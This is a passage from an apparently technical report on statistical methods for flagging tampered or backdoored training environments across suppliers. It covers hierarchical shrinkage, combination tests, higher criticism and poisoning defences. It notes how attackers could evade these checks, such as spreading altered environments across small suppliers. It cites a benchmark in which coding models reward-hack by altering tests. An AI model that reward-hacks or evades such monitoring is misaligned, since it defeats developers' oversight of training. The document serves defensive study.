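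When deciding what to flag, the developer should look at an environment's whole estimated excess, not only at its distance from the supplier's average. Otherwise, a supplier that tampered with all its environments would raise the average they are judged against.

### Estimating the variances

The developer doesn't know τ and ω in advance, so empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the data and then treat the estimates as exact. In the two-level model, each observed excess has a total variance of τ² + s², so the developer can choose the values of μ and τ that make the observed excesses most probable. Environments with few rollouts still contribute to this estimate, even though the developer can learn little about each one separately.

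Full Bayes methods also put a prior distribution on μ, τ and ω, and average over the plausible values, usually by simulation. The difference from empirical Bayes matters most when there are few groups. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss experiments at eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test. The largest estimated effect was 28 points with a standard error of 15, and the smallest was −3 with a standard error of 16. The most probable value of τ was zero, so an empirical Bayes analysis would give all eight schools the same estimate and leave no uncertainty about whether their effects differed. The full Bayes analysis gave the top school an effect of 11 points and the bottom one 6 points, each with a standard deviation of 8.

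In the running example, 5,000 environments are enough to estimate the spread between environments well, but there are only 50 suppliers from which to estimate ω. If the supplier averages follow a normal distribution, the standard error of their estimated variance is about 20% of the variance itself. Much of that variance may be noise, so the estimate of ω can easily be zero by chance. Full Bayes therefore seems safer for the supplier level.

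### Do hierarchical models make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that with a good hierarchical model the multiple testing problem usually disappears. A Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens the interval around it. A hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other instead. For two groups with equal sampling variance, the z-score of the difference between them is multiplied by

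1 / √(1 + s²/τ²),

which is always below 1. With 64 rollouts and τ = 0.05, the factor is 0.62, so a difference with a z-score of 3 drops to 1.9. With 512 rollouts it is 0.91 and the difference stays clear. The correction is therefore strongest where noise dominates, and the number of comparisons doesn't enter into it directly.

Their main evidence is a simulation based on the coaching experiments. They drew true effects for eight schools from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, added about as much noise as in the real data, and compared all 28 pairs of schools. The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions, along with results from a second simulation in which the true effects varied more.

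| | Pairs declared different | Share of those with the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation 5, separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| True standard deviation 5, hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| True standard deviation 10, separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| True standard deviation 10, hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

In the first simulation, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of repetitions, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The model can also be less strict than a classical correction. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, the hierarchical model supported more confident claims than a false discovery procedure did, because the true differences between states are large.

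These results show that shrinkage can replace a multiple-testing correction. But the simulated effects came from a normal distribution, as the hierarchical model assumed, so the simulations can't show what happens when a few effects are far from the rest. The argument also requires exchangeability, which here means that before seeing the data, nobody has reason to expect a larger effect in one group than in another. Gelman and colleagues say they rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero and worry more about getting its sign or size wrong. They accept that true zeros can make sense in genetics, where there are a few real effects and a vast number of null ones, and that false discovery methods may suit that field.

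Monitoring for tampering looks more like genetics than education research. The developer wants to know whether someone altered an environment, and for nearly every environment the answer is no. Even an unaltered environment's pass rate never exactly equals its prediction, so a null hypothesis of zero excess is always false. A single bell curve for all the true effects doesn't separate altered environments from unaltered ones.

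The running example shows how a normal prior can hide tampering. The scores have a sampling variance of 1. If 0.4% of environments have a true shift of 2 and the rest have none, the variance of the true shifts is about 0.016. A normal prior with that variance gives w = 0.016, so a score of 4 shrinks to about 0.07. The two-groups model, which treats tampered and clean environments separately, gives the same environment a 62% chance of having been tampered with and an expected shift of 1.2. The normal model avoids false alarms here by shrinking the shifts caused by tampering along with the noise. In about one round in five, the estimated variance of the true shifts would be zero or less, and every environment would get the same estimate.

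Shrinkage can improve the ranking of environments only when they have different amounts of data or when the model adds information such as the supplier. If every environment has the same number of rollouts and the same prior, shrinkage moves all the scores the same proportion of the way toward the prior mean, so their order doesn't change.

Gelman and colleagues would probably reply that this calls for a better model, since they blame multiple testing problems on insufficient modelling. That seems right, but they also admit that their approach relies more heavily on the model. A developer who uses it has to get the distribution of true effects roughly right, including the far tail, where there is almost no data.

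### Turning posterior probabilities into a list of flags

Once a model separates clean from tampered environments, the developer can use its posterior probabilities in a simple false discovery rule, which Newton and colleagues proposed for gene expression data in 2004. Let cᵢ be the probability that environment i is clean, given all the data. The developer sorts the environments from smallest c to largest and flags the longest list, starting from the smallest, whose average c is at most q. Given the data, the expected number of false flags is the sum of the c values on the list, so the average c is the expected share of flags that are false.

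Suppose the five smallest values are 2%, 5%, 11%, 20% and 38%. The first four average 9.5% and all five average 15.2%, so at q = 0.10 the developer flags four, although the fourth has a 20% chance of being clean.

This rule gives a stronger guarantee than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it limits the expected false share of each list, given its data, without counting empty rounds as successes. It is correspondingly stricter in the running example, where a lone flag requires a score of about 4.9 instead of 4.1. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, including the assumed rate of tampering.

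With a continuous model such as the normal one, the developer first has to define a problem, for example as a true excess above 0.10. The value of c is then 1 minus the exceedance probability. None of the three environments in the first table would be close to being flagged at q = 0.10, since the lowest c is 79%.

### Small hospitals and the Hospital Compare dispute

Shrinkage can also hide problems in small units. The best-documented case is Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare published death rates for heart attack patients. The model adjusted for patients' age and health and gave each hospital an effect drawn from a single normal distribution. A hospital with few patients therefore received an estimate close to the national average, almost regardless of how many died.

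Some shrinkage is necessary. Ash and colleagues point out that a hospital with two heart attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. They put the national rate at about 16% and consider a true rate outside 5% to 25% extremely unlikely. In one dataset they cite, a quarter of 4,171 hospitals had fewer than five heart attack patients a year.

The dispute was about which value the estimates should shrink toward. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined records of 208,157 heart attack patients in 3,629 hospitals and found that the Medicare model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals. Its predictions improved when they added hospital volume, the number of heart attack patients a hospital treats. Similarly, Ross, Normand and Wang (2010), in *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality for three common medical conditions*, found lower mortality at higher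 volume for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, in more than 4,000 hospitals for each condition.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) put the criticism more bluntly in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, calling the finding of average risk at small hospitals a mistake. No single small hospital has enough patients to show that its prediction is wrong, but the combined data from all of them show that the sum of the predictions is clearly too low. The group, which includes two members of the 2010 team, fitted several models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. The better models included volume, nursing staff, medical residents and the hospital's ability to perform heart procedures.

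The white paper took a middle position. It defended shrinkage and gave top priority to evaluating targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, such as bed count or rural location. It was more cautious about volume, for three reasons. Some small hospitals perform well, and a low-volume target would be unfair to them. Poor quality may cause low volume, because patients stay away. Small hospitals may also have sicker patients in ways that records don't capture. This last objection is hard to settle with predictive tests, because adding volume would improve the predictions whether the extra deaths came from worse care or from sicker patients.

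The same check works for environments. Suppose 500 environments have 8 rollouts each, and their average excess is 0.05. With the values in the first table, the estimate for an environment with that excess shrinks to 0.004, which looks harmless, but the average over all 500 has a standard error of 0.008, so the group is about six standard errors above its prediction. If the developer shrinks every estimate toward a common average without checking such groups, an attacker could avoid detection by spreading altered environments across many small suppliers, or by altering only environments that the model rarely attempts.

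A model can fix this by letting the target depend on known characteristics, so that θ ~ N(μ + γx, τ²), where x might be the supplier's size or the number of rollouts. According to the white paper, characteristics may help to estimate a hospital's results but must not change the standard of comparison. The same condition matters here, because a developer that compared small suppliers only with each other would miss an excess common to all of them.

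Even with better targets, classifying small units involves a trade-off between missing bad ones and wrongly flagging average ones. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality and tried to classify them. OR Manager (2016) reports that at low case volumes, hierarchical models missed 90.6% of the low-quality hospitals, while ordinary models missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the ordinary models classed as low-quality were really average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical models. Glance and colleagues conclude that hierarchical models may be the better choice if punishing an average hospital is worse than missing a poor one. The opposite is probably true for a first round of inspections, because a missed backdoor does more harm than a wasted inspection.

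### Priors with heavier tails

Under a normal prior, extreme true values are nearly impossible, so the model shrinks real outliers toward the average as well as estimates that are extreme by chance. One remedy is to use a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has a similar centre but much heavier tails. Ash and colleagues show that when the spread between hospitals equals the sampling error, a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom shrinks estimates within two standard errors of the average almost exactly as much as a normal prior does. Estimates further out shrink less, and far from the average the correction becomes a roughly fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion of the distance.

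This protects hospitals with extreme results but does little for those with few patients, whose estimates rarely lie many standard errors from the average. It may also do little for environments with weak tampering. Half of the tampered environments in the running example score below 2.

The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott introduced around 2010, gives every environment its own spread:

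θᵢ ~ N(0, λᵢ²τ²), with λᵢ drawn from the positive half of a Cauchy distribution.

The Cauchy distribution has extremely heavy tails, so most environments get a small λ and a few get a very large one. If τ and the sampling error are both 1, the weight w tends to lie close to 0 or 1, and the prior is named for this U-shaped distribution. Small scores shrink almost to zero, while large ones stay nearly unchanged. When real effects are rare, τ must be small, and the threshold between small and large scores rises to roughly √(2 log(1/τ)). If τ is 0.004, the share of tampered environments in the running example, the threshold is about 3.3, and most of the 20 tampered environments score below it.

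Mixture priors combine several distributions, for example a narrow one for ordinary units and a wide one for unusual ones. The two-groups model is one example. The white paper suggests a mixture of three normal distributions, which has eight parameters, whereas a single normal has two. But it warns that hospitals with few deaths would hardly benefit, because they have too little data to identify which component they belong to.

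A prior with heavier tails can help considerably at the supplier level. In the running example, the average score of 100 clean environments has a standard error of 0.1, and the tampering supplier's average is about 0.4, or four standard errors. Because the other 49 suppliers don't differ, the estimated variance between suppliers is only about 0.003, and a normal prior shrinks 0.4 to 0.1. If the prior instead assumes that 1 supplier in 50 has a real effect, with a typical size of 0.4, the supplier has a 90% chance of being one of the unusual ones, and its estimate is 0.34. If the assumed share were 1 in 5,000, the chance would be only 8%. This mixture prior can keep the outlier visible, but the result depends heavily on the assumed share, which the developer has to guess.

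### Drug-safety screening

Regulators have used a mixture prior for a similar task since around 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects, and in 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel published a method for finding unusual drug-event combinations among them. For each pair, he compared the number of reports, N, with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, E. Most pairs have very few reports, so the ratio N/E is unstable. For example, one report where 0.01 were expected gives a ratio of 100.

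DuMouchel's model assumes that N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the true ratio. The values of λ come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which can represent a large group of ordinary pairs and a smaller group with high ratios. The method estimates the mixture's five parameters from all the pairs together, which makes it an empirical Bayes method applied to a very large table.

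A single gamma prior is enough to show the shrinkage. With shape a and rate b, the posterior mean of λ is (a + N)/(b + E). If a = b = 2, for illustration, the pair with one report and a ratio of 100 shrinks to 1.5. A pair with 100 reports where 10 were expected has a ratio of only 10, but it shrinks only to 8.5 and now ranks first. In the full model, the count also changes the weights of the two gamma distributions, so a pair with strong evidence shrinks less.

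The FDA later used a version of the method in routine screening. A common rule selects pairs for which the 5th percentile of the posterior is at least 2, meaning there is at least a 95% probability that the true ratio is above 2. This exceedance rule combines the size of the effect and the certainty about it in one number. Experts still have to examine the cases behind the selected pairs, because publicity about a drug can raise the number of reports and the condition that the drug treats may cause the event. A developer could use the same design for pass counts, with two beta distributions in place of the gammas, and would need the same kind of review.

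### Use in AI evaluation

Researchers have started to use hierarchical models to evaluate AI systems. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They developed it because evaluations often involve repeated attempts at tasks that belong to larger groups, and because the most advanced systems are too expensive to test many times.

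*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the nested structure of the data gave biased estimates that could produce spurious differences between AI models. Resampling whole groups of tasks accounted for the nesting, but the estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the data available. The paper also notes that evaluators still rarely use hierarchical models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a newer toolkit for small evaluations that uses classical methods. Its developers find a Bayesian approach appealing but leave it to future work.

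Evaluators and monitors would use different estimates from the same hierarchical model. An evaluator wants to know how capable the AI model is, so it averages over differences between tasks. A monitor would instead adjust for the AI model's general ability and examine the effects of environments and suppliers. An existing package could in principle fit the hierarchical model for both purposes, but a monitor would have to choose its priors separately. A normal prior that works well for averaging over tasks could shrink the estimates for the few tampered environments so close to the mean that the monitor would miss them.

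## Combining weak signals across one supplier's environments

A supplier can stand out even when none of its environments does. In the running example, tampering shifts each affected environment's score by only two standard deviations, but the supplier's average score is about four standard errors above normal because averaging cancels most of the noise.

Testing suppliers also requires far fewer tests. With 50 suppliers and a p-value cut-off of 0.001 for each, a clean collection produces at least one false flag in about 5% of rounds. The developer needed a cut-off of 0.00001 to get the same rate when testing environments individually.

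Methods for combining scores differ mainly in whether they respond to many slightly raised scores or to a few very high ones. The calculations below assume that one supplier's scores are independent, although scores from environments with the same authors and tools may not be.

### Stouffer's sum and Fisher's method

Stouffer's method, named after an American sociologist, adds the z-scores of a supplier's n environments and rescales the total:

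S = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n.

If every environment is clean, S has a standard normal distribution, so a cut-off of 0.001 means flagging the supplier when S exceeds 3.09. If k of the n environments have a shift of μ, the average of S rises to kμ/√n. In the running example, this is 20 × 2 / 10 = 4, so S exceeds 3.09 about 82% of the time.

Because S has √n in its denominator, clean environments dilute the evidence. If the same 20 tampered environments came from a supplier with 1,000 environments, the average of S would be 1.3 and the chance of a flag would be about 3%. Very small suppliers are also hard to test. A public repository that contributed 15 environments, 3 of them tampered with, would have a 6% chance of a flag.

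Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values instead:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

For a clean supplier, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With 100 environments, the 0.001 cut-off is about 267.5. A z-score of 0 adds 1.4 to F, a z-score of 2 adds 7.6 and a z-score of 4 adds 20.7, so the contribution grows faster than the score. Low scores add almost nothing, whereas in Stouffer's sum they cancel high ones. Fisher's method therefore helps when only some environments are tampered with. It flags the supplier in the running example about 99% of the time.

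### The smallest p-value and the Cauchy combination

The simplest alternative is to look only at the supplier's most suspicious environment. With n environments and a cut-off of α for the supplier, the smallest p-value has to be at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), or roughly α/n. For 100 environments and α = 0.001, α/n is 0.00001, the same threshold as a Bonferroni correction across all 5,000 environments. This method gains nothing from pooling because it flags a supplier only when one of its environments would have been flagged anyway, which happens 21% of the time in the running example.

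Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a method that also concentrates on the smallest p-values but lets several of them add up. It converts each p-value into a variable with a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and takes a weighted average:

T = Σ ωᵢ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), with weights ωᵢ that add up to 1.

The combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. For a small p, the tangent is close to 1/(πp), so it grows quickly as p shrinks. If one of 100 equally weighted environments has a p-value of 0.00001 and the rest have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.001. If two have 0.00001, it falls to 0.0005, while a test based on the smallest p-value alone would still give 0.001.

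The Cauchy distribution makes the test unusually robust to correlation. An average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, and so does an average of identical copies. Liu and Xie prove that, for small p-values, the formula also remains accurate for any correlations in between, if each pair of underlying z-scores is jointly normal. They developed the test for genetics, where researchers test tens of thousands of sets of neighbouring, strongly correlated variants and simulating each set is impractical. In *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relax the assumptions and show that, under some conditions, the test is at least as powerful as a test based on the smallest p-value when the number of p-values is very large. The test allows for correlated noise, but each p-value still has to be correct by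 itself.

Two of these methods, Stouffer's sum and the Cauchy combination, cannot handle an environment with zero passes if they use exact p-values. The exact p-value is 1, because every possible pass count is at least zero. The z-score in Stouffer's sum and the tangent in the Cauchy combination are then both minus infinity, so one very hard task with no passes would cancel all the other evidence against its supplier. Mid-p-values avoid this. At a true pass rate of 2% and 64 rollouts, the mid-p-value for zero passes is 0.86, which gives a z-score of only −1.1.

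### Many small shifts or a few large ones

The table gives the chance that each method flags a supplier with 100 environments at a cut-off of 0.001, for three patterns of tampering. The last column shows how often each method flags a clean supplier if its scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. That rate should be 0.1%.

| Method | All 100 shifted by 0.4 | 20 shifted by 2 | 4 shifted by 4 | Clean, standard deviation 1.3 |
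|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 82% | 82% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Fisher | 71% | 99% | 66% | 17% |
| Smallest p-value | 0.6% | 21% | 87% | 5% |
| Cauchy | 0.6% | 24% | 89% | 5% |

Stouffer's sum, S, and the smallest p-value detect nearly opposite patterns. Four environments with a shift of 4 raise the average of S by only 1.6, but each environment has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold for the smallest p-value. An attacker who knew that a developer used only one of these methods could choose the pattern it misses.

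Fisher's method looks like the best compromise across all columns but the last, where the clean scores are more spread out than the developer assumes. There it flags eight or nine of 50 clean suppliers. Stouffer's sum is affected much less because extra spread produces low scores as well as high ones, and they cancel. A spread of 1.3 is quite plausible for real environments, so Fisher's method seems usable only after careful calibration.

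One safer option is to run both Stouffer's sum and the smallest p-value, each with a cut-off of 0.0005. This keeps the chance of a false flag at or below 0.001 per supplier, and the pair detects at least 76% of suppliers in the second pattern and 81% in the third.

A developer can also calibrate any of these methods by shuffling the 5,000 scores among suppliers at random, recalculating the statistic for each supplier, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The 50,000 results show how the statistic behaves when supplier labels carry no information, without assuming a normal distribution or a particular spread. Shuffling breaks up any correlation between one supplier's scores, so it can't correct for that correlation.

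### Higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey told a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is delighted to find 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results itself:

HC₀.₀₅ = √n × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

The researcher's score is −0.43. The tampering supplier in the running example would have about 17 environments significant at the 5% level instead of 5, which gives a score of 5.4.

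There is nothing special about the 5% level, and another might separate the supplier from a clean one more clearly. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the highest score over a whole range of levels. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, the higher criticism statistic is

HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

usually with i up to n/2. The method therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the evidence lies in a few extreme scores or in a larger number of moderate ones.

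The smallest p-value is sometimes so small by chance that it dominates the maximum, and the probability that it pushes HC above t falls only as 1/t². Donoho and Jin therefore also propose a restricted version that ignores p-values of 1/n or less. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), gives simulated critical values for both versions. At a significance level of 0.001, the critical value is about 5 for the restricted version and about 30 for the full version, and both change little between 1,000 and 125,000 tests.

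At such a strict level, the full version behaves much like the smallest p-value. With 100 environments, a single p-value of 0.00001 gives a score of about 32, while moderate p-values rarely produce a score near 30. If the same critical values hold for 100 tests, a rough calculation gives the full version about a 25% chance of flagging the supplier with 20 shifts of 2 and a 90% chance of flagging the one with 4 shifts of 4. The restricted version has about a 90% chance in the first case and less than 20% in the second. Neither version detects both patterns well, although the method has a reputation for adapting to different patterns.

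Calibration matters for higher criticism too. The 2014 review applies it to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 leukaemia patients. The p-value was about 0.00005 when calibrated with simulated normal scores, but about 0.01 when Donoho and Jin instead shuffled the real data to remove any link between genes and type of leukaemia. The second result is still significant at conventional levels, but not at 0.001.

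### What can be detected and what can be identified

A supplier-level test shows that something is wrong somewhere among the supplier's environments, which is an easier question than which ones are affected. Mathematicians have worked out how much easier for a model in which n scores are independent and normal, a share ε of them have a shift of μ, and both depend on n:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n).

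A larger β means rarer tampering, and a larger r means stronger tampering. The interesting range is β between 1/2 and 1 and r below 1, where the affected scores are too few to move the overall sum noticeably and too weak to reliably exceed the highest clean scores.

Within this range there is a sharp detection boundary, which Yuri Ingster was the first to derive:

- r = β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for larger β.

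Below the boundary, the two error probabilities of any test add up to about 1 when n is large, as they would for a coin toss. Above it, the best possible test, which uses the exact values of β and r, makes almost no errors. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without using either value.

The second formula comes from comparing extremes. The highest of n clean scores is about √(2 ln n), and the highest of the nε shifted ones is about μ + √(2 ln(nε)). The second exceeds the first when √r + √(1 − β) is greater than 1, which is the same condition. For β below 3/4, counting moderately high scores can detect weaker shifts than looking for one extreme score. Neither the smallest p-value nor the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure achieves this improvement. Fisher's method fails throughout the range because it is essentially a sum.

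Identifying the affected scores requires a much stronger signal, roughly r > β. In the region between the two lines, a test can detect that some scores are shifted, but no method can reliably identify which. The running example as a whole falls in this region. With 20 tampered environments among 5,000, β is 0.65 and r is 0.23, which is above the detection boundary of 0.15 but far below the 0.65 needed for identification.

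These results describe very large collections, and 5,000 environments are too few for the theory to be a good guide. On average, the number of tampered environments above z = 3.5 is only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the number of clean ones there, and no other threshold does noticeably better. The restricted higher criticism statistic must reach 3.22 to be significant at the 5% level, so it would usually find nothing. Donoho and Jin got a clear separation in simulations with a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by about 2. They also calculated that, in one case above the boundary, the expected signal would remain below the typical noise level even with ten billion scores.

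Supplier labels help far more than additional data would. Within one supplier, the share of tampered environments is 20% instead of 0.4%, so β falls to 0.35 and a plain sum of the scores is enough to detect tampering. Stouffer's sum flags the right supplier 82% of the time. The individual environments are no easier to identify from their own scores, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 finds on average only 0.5 of that supplier's 20 tampered environments.

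For weak tampering in a very large collection, the best threshold is twice the shift in the affected scores. Half of the affected scores lie above the shift itself, but raising the threshold from there removes a larger share of the clean scores than of the affected ones. Donoho and Jin describe a related result about choosing which of many weak measurements to feed into a classifier. When r lies between β/3 and β, the best selection has a false discovery rate of about (β − r)/(2r), which is 88% for the running example. When the aim is to pool evidence, it can therefore be right to include many useless measurements for the sake of a few useful ones.

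### A Bayesian suspicion score

If the developer can say what tampering would probably look like, it can use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a score is with and without tampering. For normal scores and a shift of μ, an environment with score z has a likelihood ratio of exp(μz − μ²/2). Not every environment from a tampering supplier is altered, so the developer also needs ε, the chance that any one of them is. Each environment then contributes a factor of

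(1 − ε) + ε × exp(μz − μ²/2),

and the supplier's score B is the product of all its factors. With ε = 0.2 and μ = 2, the factors are as follows.

| z-score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 11.7 | 81.5 |

A low score can reduce the product by at most a fifth, because even a tampering supplier would be expected to supply a clean-looking environment four times out of five. There is no limit on how much a high score can increase it. One environment at z = 4 outweighs more than 20 at z = 0, and 20 environments at z = 2 multiply the product by about 14 million.

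The prior enters through Bayes' rule:

odds that the supplier has tampered, given its scores = odds before seeing the scores × B.

In the running example, the tampering supplier typically gets a B of about 19 million, and a clean supplier gets about 0.0002. Even if the developer's prior is that one supplier in a million tampers, a B of 19 million gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of tampering. But B varies enormously by chance, and one tampering supplier in ten would get less than about 7,500. A B of 7,500 gives an 88% probability of tampering if the prior is one in a thousand, but less than 1% if it is one in a million. The developer can also give each supplier its own prior, for example a higher one after a security breach.

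The mixture prior on supplier averages described earlier gave the same supplier a 90% probability at a prior of 1 in 50, which corresponds to a B of only about 450. The product is much more informative because it uses the whole pattern of scores. It distinguishes twenty scores around 2 and eighty around 0 from a hundred scores around 0.4, which have the same average.

B is also an e-value, so it is useful even to those who don't trust priors. Each likelihood ratio has an expected value of exactly 1 for a clean environment, so each factor of B does too, and so does their product. A clean supplier therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching B = 1,000, whatever the prior. The supplier in the running example reaches it about 95% of the time.

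The power depends on ε and μ. With the same settings, B reaches 1,000 about 70% of the time for a supplier with four shifts of size 4, but only about 13% of the time for one with 100 shifts of size 0.4. The developer can calculate B under several settings and average the results. The average is still an e-value, and with three settings it is always at least a third of the largest B.

As with Fisher's method, the main danger is a wrong null distribution. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, about 13% of clean suppliers reach 1,000. A developer who took values of 1,000 or more literally would be nearly certain that several innocent suppliers had tampered.

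### Learning from untrusted batches

The methods so far assume that the developer knows how clean environments behave. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) study how well such a baseline can be learned when some sources of data are dishonest. In their setting, many sources, such as people typing on their phones, each provide a batch of k samples. Most sources draw their samples from distributions within a distance η of a common target. The remaining fraction ε can send any data, even data chosen after seeing all the honest batches.

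They prove that the best achievable error in estimating the target is of the order of

η + ε/√k.

Knowing which samples came from the same source reduces the unavoidable error by a factor of about √k, where k is the number of samples in each batch. An attacker who controls a share ε of the batches can hide a change of up to about ε in the distribution of whole batches. A small change of size α in the distribution of single samples changes the distribution of whole batches by about α√k, so the attacker can hide it only if α is at most about ε/√k. If one supplier in 50 is dishonest and each provides 100 environments, the unavoidable error is about a tenth of what it would be without supplier labels.

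The term η doesn't shrink with more data. If honest suppliers differ from each other by a certain amount, a dishonest one can distort the estimate by about that amount without standing out.

The theory has limited direct use for a developer with 50 suppliers. It aims to estimate the clean distribution, not to identify the dishonest sources. Qiao and Valiant proved their positive result only for ε below 1/900, though they say this limit can be relaxed slightly. Their main algorithm also takes exponential time in the number of possible values, a weakness that *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addressed. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the estimator in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) needs at least about n/ε² batches, where n is now the number of possible values.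 For environments sorted into ten categories with ε = 0.02, that is about 25,000 suppliers, a number that only a collection built from tens of thousands of public repositories would approach.

If at least half of the sources are dishonest, nobody can recover the target from the batches alone, because the dishonest majority could imitate an honest majority with a different target. Qiao and Valiant point to earlier work in which a small amount of verified data helps in such cases. This is another reason for a developer to keep a set of trusted environments.

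### Training without one supplier's data

Another way to pool evidence is to measure what a supplier's data does to the trained model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group the training data by its recorded origin, such as the device or account that supplied it. For each source, they train one model with its data and one without it. If the model trained without it scores higher on a trusted test set, they remove that source's data.

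When no trusted data exist, half of each source's data is held back for evaluation. The evaluation of a source must then exclude that source's own data. In one example, 30 of 230 data points come from a compromised source. Removing that source from the training data moves the decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data still contain poisoned points on which the better model is marked wrong. Removing those points as well raises accuracy to 93%, and the test then identifies the source correctly.

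The main experiments used simple classifiers and simulated devices. With 10 data points per device and 20% of the devices compromised, the classifier without a defence was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A defence that judged data points one at a time raised accuracy to 51%, and one that judged them by device raised it to 75%. A classifier trained only on the honest data reached 90%. But with 50 data points per device and 10% of the devices compromised, judging by device lowered accuracy to 83%, from 86% with no defence, while judging data points one at a time raised it to 89%.

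The rule may explain part of this failure. It removes a source whenever the model does even slightly better without it, and makes no allowance for chance or for the number of sources tested. It therefore also removes clean sources whose data happen not to help, and when the groups are large, each mistake discards a lot of good data. Requiring a statistically significant improvement would address this.

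The method would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning environments. It needs an extra training run for each supplier, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, so a developer would probably have to use a much smaller model as a stand-in. The simulated devices were also either entirely honest or entirely compromised, whereas a supplier with 80 good environments and 20 altered ones might still improve the model overall. The attacks were designed to lower accuracy, but Guo and colleagues' backdoored models did as well as before on benign tasks. The comparison would have to include a test that reveals the backdoor, and the developer may not know what to test for.

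### Comparing rollouts in groups

A language model that reads rollouts can also benefit from seeing several at once. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a benchmark of 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, which three engineers checked. In 268 of them, the coding model earns its reward by cheating, for example by altering the tests. They tested whether six models from late 2025 could find the cheating when given records one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 63% when comparing records and 45% when reading them one at a time.

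This is only suggestive evidence for supplier-level monitoring. The groups in TRACE didn't come from suppliers, and the models judged each record separately instead of judging the group as a whole. The cheating also came from the coding model itself, not from someone altering the environment.

The models named the type of cheating more accurately when 90% of the records in a group were honest than when 25% were. They seem to need normal examples for contrast. If the same holds for tampering, a developer should mix a suspected supplier's rollouts with comparable ones from other suppliers, because tampering could look normal in a group drawn entirely from a supplier whose environments are heavily tampered with.

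## Innocent reasons for a supplier to look suspicious

The supplier-level calculations assumed that a supplier's scores are independent. But a supplier's environments often share code, graders and authors, so a harmless quirk in one tends to appear in many. Averaging over 100 environments reduces independent noise but not a shared quirk, so even a tiny quirk can make an innocent supplier look suspicious.

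### How a small correlation inflates a supplier's score

Stouffer's statistic S is the sum of a supplier's n z-scores, divided by √n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Each clean z-score has a variance of 1, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If ρ is the average correlation between two of the scores, the sum has a variance of n + n(n − 1)ρ. Dividing by n gives

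Var(S) = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 100 environments and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is 2.98, so S has a standard deviation of 1.73 instead of 1. The cut-off of 3.09 is then only 1.79 standard deviations above zero. A test meant to flag a clean supplier with probability 0.001 does so with probability 0.037. The 49 clean suppliers in the running example then produce nearly 2 false flags per round on average, instead of 0.05.

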